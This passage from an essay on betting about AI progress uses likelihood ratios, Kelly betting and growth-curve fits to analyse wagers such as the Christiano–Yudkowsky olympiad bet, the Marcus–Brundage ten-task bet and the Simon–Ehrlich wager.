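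Critics also complained that the offer did not contradict the post it answered. The post gave imminent danger a probability of just over 30%, while the bets were worth taking only at probabilities above 50% or 75%. Barnett and Besiroglu replied that their milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave 30% to imminent danger should give the milestones much more. That is right, but "much more than 30%" may still be less than 75%. The post's author also denied that dangerous AI would need to drive cars or handle dishes. He expected the danger to come from AI that was extremely good at software engineering.

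Others called the offer misleading because it came with no argument for long timelines. Barnett answered that it was "a bet, and only a bet", and that fewer people would offer bets if each one required hours of writing. That is a fair reason to bet without writing an essay, but he and Besiroglu had presented the offer as a counter to a claim about imminent danger, so readers had reason to ask how the milestones were relevant to that claim.

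### Who accepts, and why

The people most likely to accept a public bet at fixed odds are those who think the odds are wrong, and people who know the benchmark well are best placed to notice. Barnett had not looked through the MATH problems when he offered his bet. He downloaded them two months later and found that many needed only routine substitution. He also learned then that the 6.9% record belonged to a version of GPT-2, already an old system. A reader who had checked these things beforehand could have won money from him without any particular view of the future of AI.

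Few readers seem to have bet. Tomás B. remarked that being the only person to take the even-odds bet should perhaps have worried him. Another commenter wondered whether people with short timelines really believed in them, given how few had bet. Barnett thought these people hadn't realised how weak the benchmarks were. The low uptake fits both explanations, so it is poor evidence about what readers believed.

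Some people bet for reasons other than money. Helm-Burger wanted to convince others that he took his beliefs seriously, and said the sum would hardly affect his life. deBoer wrote in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* that offering a bet was the only way left to get scepticism taken seriously. People with such motives may accept a bet with a lower chance of winning, so the odds reveal less about their beliefs, especially when the stakes are small. Suppose the attention from an even-odds bet is worth $100 to a bettor. With $500 at stake, she breaks even with a 40% chance of winning instead of 50%. With $50,000 at stake, she breaks even at 49.9%.

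One critic of the 2022 offer said that $1,000 was too little to show any seriousness. Another reader replied that at certain times the sum would have been nearly lifesaving for people he knew. Both could be right, because how much seriousness a stake shows depends on how much the money means to the bettor. The stakes in the 2026 growth bet are harder to dismiss, since one participant, Andrew Ho, risked $200,000.

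### Money that comes late

Money may also be worth less to the winner than to the loser. If AI transforms the world by 2030, a few hundred dollars may not matter much to anyone. Suppose Helm-Burger thought a dollar would be worth half as much if he won as if he lost. The $500 he stood to win would then count as $250. With *p* as the probability that he wins, he would break even when

250 × *p* = 1,500 × (1 − *p*),

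which gives about 86% instead of 75%. Someone who thought the milestones 80% likely and valued money this way would turn the bet down, and others might mistake that for doubt. The same discount weakens what acceptance shows about a sceptic. If Barnett valued money in this way, he could have accepted his side while thinking the milestones 85% likely.

A long bet can also cost bettors the returns they could have earned elsewhere. A commenter complained that Helm-Burger's side of the bet tied up money for eight years to earn 33%, less than an index fund might return. This objection applies only if the bettors set the money aside. The parties to the growth bet agreed not to, and rely on one another's honour and reputation.

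Long Bets, a service for long-term wagers, holds the money while a bet runs. According to *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, both sides put up equal stakes, and the winner's chosen charity receives the stakes plus half the investment income. The post compares this with putting one's own stake in a charitable fund that earns 7% a year and keeps all its income. On these terms, a bettor who is 60% sure of winning breaks even on a six-year bet, and one who is 75% sure breaks even on a sixteen-year bet. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year bet requires about 66% confidence, so two people who put the probability of a claim at 60% and 40% would both decline it. A one-year bet requires only about 52%, so short-term bets largely avoid this problem.

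Besiroglu had proposed a way to settle long-term bets early, and the 2022 offer included a version of this with two-year contracts. In *Tamay's Shortform* (2022), he suggests that after a few years both bettors privately report their current probabilities to an intermediary. Either bettor may then end the bet, and the payout depends on how far the average of the two reports is from the original odds. To keep the reports honest, each bettor must accept further bets at the probability they reported.

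A commenter pointed out that one bettor could have to pay the other even if neither had changed their mind. Suppose two people bet at even odds, one believing the claim 90% likely and the other 45%. Their average is 67.5%, above the 50% implied by even odds, so the first bettor gets paid at the first review. The procedure treats the original odds as the midpoint between the two beliefs, which they need not be.

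A bet on human extinction has a more basic problem, because nobody could collect after winning it. The optimist can solve this by paying in advance. Caplan (2017) paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world before 2030. Caplan saw this mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which money doubles in thirteen years. The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from a loan, since a mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended. A pessimist who could borrow from a bank at a real rate below 5.5% would do better to take the loan than the bet, however certain he was of doom. Yudkowsky said that he conceived the bet half in jest, to exploit Caplan's habit of winning bets, and that it did not necessarily reflect a strong belief.

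In 2024 Vasco Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group, on behalf of Greg Colbourn. Colbourn agreed to pay back twice as much, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. He put the chance that he would never have to repay at about 50%, the break-even point ignoring interest. But he said his main motive was to show how seriously he took the danger. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports a smaller bet with Colbourn on similar terms, $250 up front against $500 by 2030.

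Bets on benchmarks seldom need advance payment. A commenter suggested it to Helm-Burger, who replied that he was betting on frightening progress, not the end of the world.

### Long odds on ten tasks

The odds can reveal much more about one side than the other. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, and Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI succeeds, and Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if it fails.

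Ordinary adults can do four of the tasks: follow a new film, understand a new novel, write short biographies without invented facts, and master a new video game within hours. Two more, writing legal briefs and writing bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines, require professional skill. The remaining four are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Brundage can win only if AI manages at least two of these last four.

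Brundage breaks even if the probability of success is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%, so he appears to have been very confident. If the ten tasks were equally likely and independent, he would need to give each one about an 89% chance. Marcus should take the bet at any probability below 91%, so he might have thought success 85% likely or impossible. An update to their announcement includes a warning not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

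*2025 in AI predictions* records a separate forecast by Marcus that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. This forecast is better evidence of his view than the bet is, although he attached no probability to it. On the Metaculus page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. If they were right, Brundage had offered far more generous odds than he needed to.

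The two men also pledged to donate their own stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities. If Brundage thinks Marcus's choice would do half as much good as his own, his potential gain and loss are both halved. He still breaks even at 91%, but he has less reason to be careful.

The bet is still open in December 2026. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* in September that the number of tasks AI had solved was "approximately zero". But he is a party to the bet, and a panel of judges will decide it. The judges must assess what AI could do at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, even if no one has tried. Their count could therefore be higher than a count of what AI has already done.

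### Stated probabilities

A participant in a scored survey gives a single number, which says more than a limit does. The squared-error score gives her a reason to make the number honest. If she believes a claim has probability *q* but reports *r*, her expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on her report, so she minimises her expected penalty by reporting what she believes. If she believes 70% and reports 90%, the expected penalty rises from 0.21 to 0.25. This gives her a reason to report honestly only if she cares about her score, and many surveys give participants little reason to.

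Barnett bet on the MATH benchmark without first looking at its problems, even though having money at stake is supposed to give bettors a reason to check their beliefs. His comments are more useful than his bets for working out what he expected, because they include probabilities, dates and explanations. The bets are evidence that he was willing to lose money if he was wrong.

Caplan goes further and treats a general refusal to bet as a sign that people privately know they are ignorant. People have many other reasons to refuse bets on distant or catastrophic outcomes, but fewer to refuse a bet on next year's benchmark score. If someone says a score is 90% likely to be reached within a year, then declines to bet on it at even odds for an affordable sum under a clear resolution rule, others have a reason to doubt that 90% is their real estimate.

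## How much one result counts: the likelihood ratio

When two forecasters put different probabilities on the same claim, the result favours whoever thought that result more likely. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly. It is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave. Suppose Ann gives a claim 60% and Ben gives it 20%. If it comes true, the likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3 to 1 for Ann. If it turns out false, Ann had given that result 40% and Ben 80%, so the ratio is 2 to 1 for Ben.

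The calculation is the same when the probabilities come from two models of AI progress. An onlooker who wants to know which model to believe starts with some odds between them (her prior odds) and uses Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, to get new ones (her posterior odds):

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

If she began at even odds between Ann's model and Ben's, a yes moves her to 3:1 in favour of Ann's, or 75%. If she began by thinking Ben's model nine times as likely, a yes moves her odds on Ann's from 1:9 to 3:9, or from 10% to 25%, and she still favours Ben's. The yes triples the odds in both cases, so people who disagree about which model is right can agree on how much a result counts.

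Likelihood ratios from successive results multiply, but their logarithms add, which is often easier to work with. The base-2 logarithm of a likelihood ratio gives the evidence in bits, so one bit doubles the odds, two bits quadruple them and ten bits multiply them by about a thousand. For example, if a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, each flip that lands heads is one bit of evidence that it has two heads.

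### The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky chose the International Mathematical Olympiad as something to bet on. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI system would win gold at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave gold a 16% chance or more. Christiano published the terms in February 2022 in a LessWrong post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The stakes were what he called "epistemic credit", meaning how seriously people should take each man's views afterwards. He encouraged Yudkowsky to name a higher probability, which would earn Yudkowsky more credit if he was right. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

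| Result | Yudkowsky's probability | Christiano's probability | Likelihood ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system wins gold | 16% | 8% | 2 for Yudkowsky | 1 |
| No AI system wins gold | 84% | 92% | 1.095 for Christiano | 0.13 |

Christiano gave the same values in the discussion, rounding the second to an eighth of a bit.

The terms were somewhat ambiguous. Christiano meant an AI built before the olympiad it entered, while Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, disagreed about whether a new system that solved the 2024 problems would count. Christiano replied on the market's page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he would judge only by the 2025 olympiad. He would concede if a company credibly announced that a system built before 15 July had fully solved enough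 problems for gold within the contestants' limit of four and a half hours a day. After Google and OpenAI announced their gold medals that month, the market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

The wording affects how much credit a forecaster gets, as well as the verdict. Christiano said he would have gone up to about 10% if systems had until the end of 2025 to attempt that year's problems. With that wording, a yes has a likelihood ratio of 1.6, or 0.68 bits, so about a third of Yudkowsky's bit depends on a detail the two never agreed on.

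Neither system solved the hardest problem, as Christiano had expected. The blog post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls the outcome of the bet less than clear-cut because much of his doubt was about that problem. But Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio. Even if he had said 8%, twice Christiano's figure, the result would have favored Christiano by only 0.06 bits.

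How much credit a forecaster gets also depends on who they are compared with. A reader of the post gave gold a 30% chance, based on little more than an intuition that it would be easier than most people thought. The result favours this reader over Christiano by 1.9 bits and over Yudkowsky by 0.9 bits.

### How much the bet could be expected to show

Before the result, nobody knew whether the bet would yield a whole bit or an eighth of one. The average can be worked out from the two forecasts, though neither man published it. If Yudkowsky's 16% is right, there is a 16% chance of one bit in his favour and an 84% chance of 0.131 bits against him, which makes

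0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.131 = 0.05 bits

in his favour on average. If Christiano's 8% is right, the average is

0.92 × 0.131 − 0.08 × 1 = 0.04 bits

in Christiano's favour. (Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) It would therefore take about 20 independent bets of this kind to gather one bit if the probability is really 16%, and about 25 if it is really 8%.

Luck can easily outweigh averages this small. If someone ran 20 such bets and 16% was the right probability for each, two or fewer would resolve yes about 36% of the time, and the whole record would then favour the wrong forecast, 8%.

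The average is low because the odds are lopsided. Christiano remarked that Yudkowsky would probably want more credit for a gold medal than he would get if their forecasts had been one third and two thirds. A yes has a likelihood ratio of 2 in both cases, but in the second a no also has a ratio of 2, in the other direction. The expected information is then a third of a bit whoever is right, so three such bets provide as much as 20 or more like the olympiad bet. In the olympiad bet, a no was the more likely result but provided almost no evidence. Christiano would have had to win eight such bets to make up for losing one. He said he would have preferred to be nearer 50% himself, with Yudkowsky taking the more surprising position, but they could not find a bet like that.

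If Yudkowsky had claimed 40% instead of 16%, a gold medal would have gained him 2.3 bits, but a failure would have lost him about 0.6 bits, nearly five times the loss at 16%. Christiano wanted a definite number in advance because a forecaster who says "at least 16%" can later feel that he deserves credit for 40% without having accepted the larger risk.

### Money as a weight on beliefs

Christiano first explained the credit with what he called a mixture of experts, in which someone takes a weighted average of several people's forecasts and adjusts the weights as results come in. If he and Yudkowsky had started with equal weights, he wrote, a gold medal should make Yudkowsky's weight twice Christiano's, and a failure should make Christiano's 1.1 times Yudkowsky's. He added that this is equivalent to them betting their credit by the Kelly rule.

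The Kelly rule tells a gambler what fraction of her money to stake if she wants it to grow as fast as possible over many bets. If a contract that pays $1 costs *m* and she thinks the claim has probability *p*, higher than *m*, she should stake

(*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*)

of her money on it. If she thinks the probability is lower than *m*, she should stake (*m* − *p*)/*m* of it on the other side. Staking everything would maximise her average winnings on a single bet, but one loss would then ruin her.

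*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves that if every trader follows the Kelly rule and takes the price as given, the price at which purchases balance sales is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their money. If the outcome is yes, each trader's money is multiplied by *p*/*m*, where *p* is her probability of yes and *m* is the price. If it is no, her money is multiplied by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*). Bayes' rule uses the same factors, so if a trader's share of the money at the start is the prior probability that her beliefs are correct, her share at the end is the posterior probability.

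Suppose each man in the olympiad bet starts with $1,000 of credit. The price settles at 12%, halfway between their probabilities. Yudkowsky stakes about 4.5% of his money, or $45, on gold, and Christiano stakes a third of his, or $333, against it. After a gold medal, Yudkowsky has $1,333 and Christiano has $667, a ratio of 2. After a failure, Christiano has $1,045 and Yudkowsky has $955, a ratio of 1.095. Both ratios match the table. When Christiano spoke of doubling Yudkowsky's weight, he was offering to risk a third of his credit for the chance to increase it by less than a twentieth.

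Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 such traders with equal money and randomly chosen beliefs, who bet repeatedly on the same kind of event. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the richest traders were those who believed its probability was near two thirds. The price had moved because money had passed to the more accurate traders, even though no trader had changed her mind. Suppose each forecast receives a penalty equal to the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to what happened. Then, for any sequence of outcomes, the market's total penalty exceeds the best trader's by at most the logarithm of one over her starting share of the money. If she starts with a hundredth of the money, that limit is 6.6 bits, however many rounds they play.

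A single bettor can use the same idea to test a forecaster. *Testing by betting* (Shafer 2021) proposes that statisticians report evidence against a claim as the factor by which a bettor multiplied her money betting against it. She must declare her bet before the result, and she buys it at the price the forecaster considers fair. Anyone could have tested Christiano's 8% by paying $1 for a contract that pays $2 if AI wins gold and 91 cents if it does not. That price is fair by his own probability, because 0.08 × $2 + 0.92 × $0.91 is about $1. The payoffs are the likelihood ratios of a 16% forecast to his 8%, which are 16/8 if AI wins gold and 84/92 if it does not. Shafer shows that any bet of this kind implies an alternative set of probabilities, and that the factor by which the money grows is the likelihood ratio between that alternative and the forecaster's claim.

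The bettor could have put her whole dollar on gold at 8% and collected $12.50. The implied alternative would then be that gold was certain, which neither man believed, so the payoff is weaker evidence against Christiano than it looks. If she had lost, she would also have had nothing left to bet next time. Shafer recommends choosing bets by the average logarithm of the payoff, as Kelly did, because evidence from successive bets multiplies.

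Shafer suggests that multiplying one's money by 5 might merit attention and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might count as conclusive. Vovk (2020), in *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"*, relates these factors to p-values. By an old rule of thumb, a p-value of 5%, the conventional threshold for a significant finding, corresponds roughly to a factor of 3.2, and a p-value of 1% to a factor of 10. A factor of 2 is below all of these. At the average rate worked out above, reaching a factor of 100 would take more than 130 independent olympiad bets.

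In a long series of bets, someone could keep betting until she happens to be ahead and then stop, but there is a limit on how far this can mislead. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) explain in *E-values as statistical evidence* that if the forecaster's probabilities are right, the chance that a bettor ever multiplies her starting money by 100 is at most 1%, no matter how long she plays or when she stops. The chance that she ever doubles it is at most a half, which is not much protection against being misled.

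### The dispute over doubling

A commenter on Christiano's post accepted that Yudkowsky should get one bit, but not that anyone should therefore give him twice the weight. Neither man had put much effort into the olympiad question. The commenter would have multiplied Yudkowsky's relative weight by about 1.05 after a gold medal, and Christiano's by about 1.005 after a failure.

Christiano largely agreed and gave several reasons for a smaller update. People already have other evidence about him and Yudkowsky, and it overlaps with the result of the bet. Neither of them held a careful view. The bet also compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, but people want to know whose model is right. He moved the passage about doubling into a footnote, where he still endorsed the method in general but said it would be reasonable in this case not to update much in either direction.

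The standard way to express such doubts in Kelly betting is to stake only a fixed share of what the rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to following the full rule with a probability between one's own and the market's. A gambler who stakes 20% of the recommended amount, for example, bets as if her probability were a weighted average, with one fifth of the weight on her own estimate and four fifths on the market price.

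If both men stake 7% of the full amount in the invented market, where the price is 12%, they bet as if their probabilities were 12.3% and 11.7%. A gold medal then shifts their relative weight by a factor of 1.05 and a failure shifts it by 1.006, almost exactly what the commenter proposed. The commenter's two figures are therefore consistent, and they give the men's stated numbers about 7% of the trust that the original passage gave them. One bet can't show whether 7% is too low, but 100% was plainly too high, since Christiano himself did not trust his number that much.

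### Whose guess, whose model

"Yudkowsky was right" could mean that his probability for this question was better than Christiano's, that his model of AI progress is better than Christiano's, or that models like his, held by anyone, are better than models like Christiano's. The likelihood ratio of 2 applies only to the first claim, because 16% and 8% were two people's guesses about one question. To evaluate the other two, we need the probability of the result under the models themselves.

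Christiano's guess was only loosely tied to his model. Early in the 2021 conversation he put less than 4% on success by the end of 2025. He went up to 8% after looking up some olympiad problems and the scores needed for medals, though he had learned nothing new about AI. If someone had recorded the bet before he looked these up, a gold medal would have been two bits of evidence for Yudkowsky instead of one, even though neither man's model of AI would have been different.

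Christiano made this point himself before the 2025 contest, on the page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He described his early figures as a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field (he had competed at the olympiad), made worse because Yudkowsky had picked the prediction he most disagreed with. He said the error was "not really about AI forecasting", since he had corrected it within a week. But he also said that public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. That surprise was about AI, and it didn't depend on his having made the bet.

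Testing the broadest claim requires knowing what people with each kind of model generally expected. A commenter in 2022 thought that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%. Another took Yudkowsky's side but said it was probably for different reasons. The play-money market stood at 58% until one sceptical reader bet it down to 40%. Evidently people didn't need to share Yudkowsky's model to expect gold. Suppose that people who expect AI to advance in sudden jumps gave gold a 22% chance on average, and people who expect smooth progress gave it 20%. The gold medal would then favour the sudden-jump models by a likelihood ratio of 1.1, or about 0.14 bits. If the smooth-progress group had been more optimistic, the medal would have counted against the sudden-jump models, even though Yudkowsky won.

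Chugg and colleagues describe a similar gap in statistics. File-compression software can shorten the output of some standard random number generators, which it could hardly ever do if the output were truly random. The amount of shortening works as a bet against randomness and implies an alternative set of probabilities. But nobody would conclude that the generator follows those probabilities, because they come from the design of the compression software. The shortening is therefore strong evidence against randomness but almost no evidence for the alternative. In the same way, a gold medal is evidence against models that gave it an 8% chance, but it doesn't show which of the many models that gave it a higher probability is right.

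When Christiano published the terms, he listed what the bet would not test, and the list covers most of what he and Yudkowsky disagreed about. He called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. It could not test how well trends extrapolate, because AI olympiad results had almost no past trend. He expects progress to be continuous in crowded fields, but few people had been investing in theorem proving, so a jump there would not contradict him. Theorem proving also has little economic value, so the bet could not test his view that investors will invest heavily in valuable uses of AI before it transforms the world.

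He published it more than three years before the result, so it was not an excuse for losing. He also thought the result would be significant evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, and said in advance how far he would change his mind. The two statements are compatible, because someone can learn from a result that does not help decide between his model and his opponent's. But by the time the bet ended, one reader of the thread had lost track of which models had produced the disagreement.

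### How auxiliary assumptions weaken the evidence

A model of how fast AI improves gives a probability for a benchmark result only when combined with further assumptions, called auxiliary assumptions. To predict an olympiad gold, for example, one also has to assume something about which problems the organisers will set, how many of them a contestant must solve for gold, and whether a company will build a system for the purpose. If one of these assumptions is wrong, the result may not be evidence about either model.

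The loss is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose one model gives a result 80% and another gives it 30%. If the result occurs, the likelihood ratio is 80/30, or 2.67. Now suppose that half the time the result depends on something unrelated to either model, which is as unpredictable as a coin flip. The first model then gives the result

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%,

and the second gives it

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 50% = 40%.

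The ratio falls to 65/40, or 1.63. In bits, the evidence drops from 1.4 to 0.7.

Random influences on a result weaken the evidence most when the models make confident predictions. If one model gives a result a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0, a single clean observation rules one of them out. If a coin flip decides the result half the time, those probabilities become 75% and 25%, and the likelihood ratio is only 3, the highest that any disagreement between the models can then produce. If a coin flip decides it a tenth of the time, the limit is 19. So if someone thinks there is a one in ten chance that leaked answers, a strange problem set or an odd ruling will decide a bet, they should never get more than about four bits of evidence from it.

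In the olympiad bet, both men's numbers depended on an auxiliary assumption about which problems would be chosen. Christiano thought that machines would find some types of problem easy, such as geometry and certain kinds of equation, and that these would be enough for gold in 10 to 20% of years. A commenter who had served on the jury of a harder contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, gave the 2015 olympiad as an example. Its five easiest problems were two in geometry that a computer could solve by brute calculation, an easy one in combinatorics, and two involving types of equation that suit specialised software. A program built for such problems might have solved all five without coming close to solving the sixth. Two models with opposite predictions about whether AI would ever solve the sixth problem could therefore have given gold much the same probability that year. Epoch AI found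 that the 2025 problems were also favourable to AI when it compared them with what AI systems could already solve.

Christiano had tried to avoid this with his 4% forecast for the hardest problem, but his procedure chose that problem by its position in the paper and its field, and a problem that is very hard for people may be easy for a computer. One reader pointed out that the third problem in 2005 has a one-line proof if someone has already written the right software. Christiano agreed this could happen and thought he should then lose some credit on what he called a technicality.

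Auxiliary assumptions also affect how evidence adds up. Suppose two people bet on scores on five benchmarks, and all five depend on companies continuing to spend heavily on training. If a financial crisis stops the spending, it may decide all five bets, and multiplying the five ratios would then count the crisis five times. Multiplying is correct only if each ratio uses probabilities that take the earlier results into account. After July 2025, Christiano and Yudkowsky would both have given a high probability to AI winning gold again in 2026, so a second medal would have been almost no evidence about which of them to believe.

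### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

The best-known bet about the future shows that a result can be weak evidence even when the terms are clear and the loser pays. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich expected population growth to exhaust natural resources and make them much more expensive, while the economist Julian Simon expected human ingenuity to keep them cheap. Ehrlich chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten), and they bet on whether $200 worth of each would cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich paid Simon $576. People have since cited the result as proof that scarcity is not a serious problem.

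*Luck or Skill* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) calculates who would have won Simon and Ehrlich's bet if it had started in other years. Ehrlich would have won in 61.2% of the 98 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2007, and the 1980s were among his 15 worst. A longer bet would not have helped Simon much, since Ehrlich would also have won in 59% of the 25-year periods.

These percentages are less reliable than they look because the 98 ten-year periods overlap. They include only about ten separate decades, and a single boom in metal prices appears in many of the periods. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) looked at each metal separately and found that the two men would have split the decades about evenly. It also found that nickel and chromium would have counted for Ehrlich if the bet had ended in 1989.

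Ehrlich's frequent wins do not show that he was right about scarcity. In the study by Kiel and colleagues, his average gain over ten years was 10.5%, or about 1% a year, far less than the steep rise he expected. Our World in Data reports that prices in 2020 were not very different from those in 1900, although the world was producing about 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. The article sides with Simon because of this long record and calls the bet a poor test of either view.

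If Simon's view is correct and long-run prices are roughly flat, the chance of a fall over any given decade should be about 40 to 50%, judging by how often prices fell in the past. Ehrlich never stated a probability, but if his view made a fall only 20% likely, which is a guess, then Simon's win has a likelihood ratio of 2 to 2.5. That is 1 to 1.3 bits, about as much evidence as Yudkowsky got from the olympiad.

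Even this may overstate how much the bet's result counts, because both men assumed that a metal's price measures its scarcity. Prices also respond to recessions, cartels, wars and speculation, as Kiel and colleagues note. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, further argues that prices reflect how scarce resources are relative to one another, so all of them could be running out without the prices showing it. If he is right, Ehrlich's loss in 1990 settled a question about metal prices but provided almost no evidence about whether resources were running out.

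## What rival growth models predict for the next year or two

Christiano and Yudkowsky guessed their probabilities for an olympiad gold rather than deriving them from a model of AI progress. Growth models of the time horizon are easier to test because each one is a formula that gives a probability for every possible result, once its parameters are chosen and measurement error is allowed for. But formulas whose forecasts differ enormously over the next four years can give almost the same probabilities for next year.

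### The formulas

Let *h*₀ be the time horizon today and *h* the time horizon *t* months from now. If growth is exponential with a doubling time of *T* months, then

*h* = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*).

Superexponential growth has several versions. In a simple one, each doubling takes a fixed fraction *r* less time than the one before. The first doubling takes *T* months, the next takes *T*(1 − *r*), and *n* doublings together take *T* × (1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*)/*r*. Solving for *n* gives the number of doublings after *t* months:

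*n* = log(1 − *rt*/*T*) / log(1 − *r*), so that *h* = *h*₀ × 2^*n*.

If *T* is 4.3 months and *r* is 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 43 months, because the doublings get so short that infinitely many fit into that time. Anyone who uses this formula must expect it to fail before then. Other versions accelerate more gently, such as one in which the logarithm of the horizon follows a quadratic curve and never reaches infinity.

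An S-curve has a ceiling, *C*:

*h* = *C* / (1 + (*C*/*h*₀ − 1) × 2^(−*t*/*T*)).

Far below the ceiling, logistic growth is almost exponential. It reaches its inflection point at half the ceiling, where the growth rate, in doublings per month, has already fallen to half its initial value.

As an illustration, suppose the time horizon starts at 5 hours, *T* is 4.3 months in every formula, and *r* is 10%.

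| Months from the start | Exponential | Superexponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 hours | S-curve, ceiling 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 hours | 13 hours | 13 hours | 12 hours |
| 12 | 35 hours | 43 hours | 34 hours | 27 hours |
| 24 | 239 hours | 1,078 hours | 194 hours | 72 hours |

The four forecasts are practically the same after six months, but after two years they range from about two weeks to half a year of full-time human work.

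These formulas describe METR's measure, not AI capability itself. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that capability has no scale on which each extra unit represents the same improvement, so nobody can say whether capability grows exponentially.

### Four curves through the same data

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gave the seven-month doubling time and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. METR also fitted a straight line and a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date) to data up to March 2025, but the exponential matched the data much better than either.

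A 2026 post on LessWrong, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reached a less definite conclusion with a different method. METR works in two stages. It first estimates a horizon for each AI system, and then draws a trend line through the horizons. The post estimates everything together, using a technique that examiners developed to compare students who had answered different questions. Each AI system has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty *b*, and the probability that the system succeeds is

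1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *a* measures how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. METR treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. In the post's version, longer tasks are harder on average, but two tasks of the same length can differ a lot. The analysis is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from a broad range of possible values for every unknown and works out which remain plausible given the results.

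The author then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, because difficulty rises with the logarithm of a task's length. All four shapes fitted METR's results about equally well and scored nearly the same when tested on predicting results left out of the fit. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches two horizons, with 95% intervals in brackets. A horizon of 125 years is one proposed threshold for AI that can fully automate coding.

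| Growth of ability | Growth of the time horizon | Reaches one month | Reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | Superexponential, as fitted | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | Superexponential | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
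| Saturating | S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

A forecaster who relies on this data must therefore choose between the curves on other grounds, such as whether she expects AI to speed up AI research. The analysis also included a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date. Fitting it to the data hardly changed the initial estimate of that date, so the data contained almost no information about it. The power-law curve allowed for slower-than-exponential growth, but the data didn't support that.

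The exponential fit gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) had earlier given a similar estimate of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. The 3.6 months that Faisal reported in November is just outside the interval. Progress may have accelerated, but METR had changed its task set by then, and the author warns that all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats human completion times as exact.

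Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the curves would probably fit the early years badly. He guessed that the exponential and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. The author refitted all four curves to the full data, and their scores were still very close. But with the early systems included, the trend has a visible kink around mid-2024, which no single smooth curve follows well. The author had not tried two straight lines that meet at the kink, so the comparison does not test whether growth changed speed once and has been steady since.

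Another disagreement concerned the 80% time horizon. "80% success on one-hour tasks" might mean an 80% success rate on a one-hour task of average difficulty, or an 80% average success rate across all one-hour tasks. The second standard is stricter because very hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. On the exponential fit, the 80% horizon reaches one month in February 2029 by the first standard and in October 2030 by the second. This 20-month gap is twice the one between the exponential and quadratic curves for the 50% horizon.

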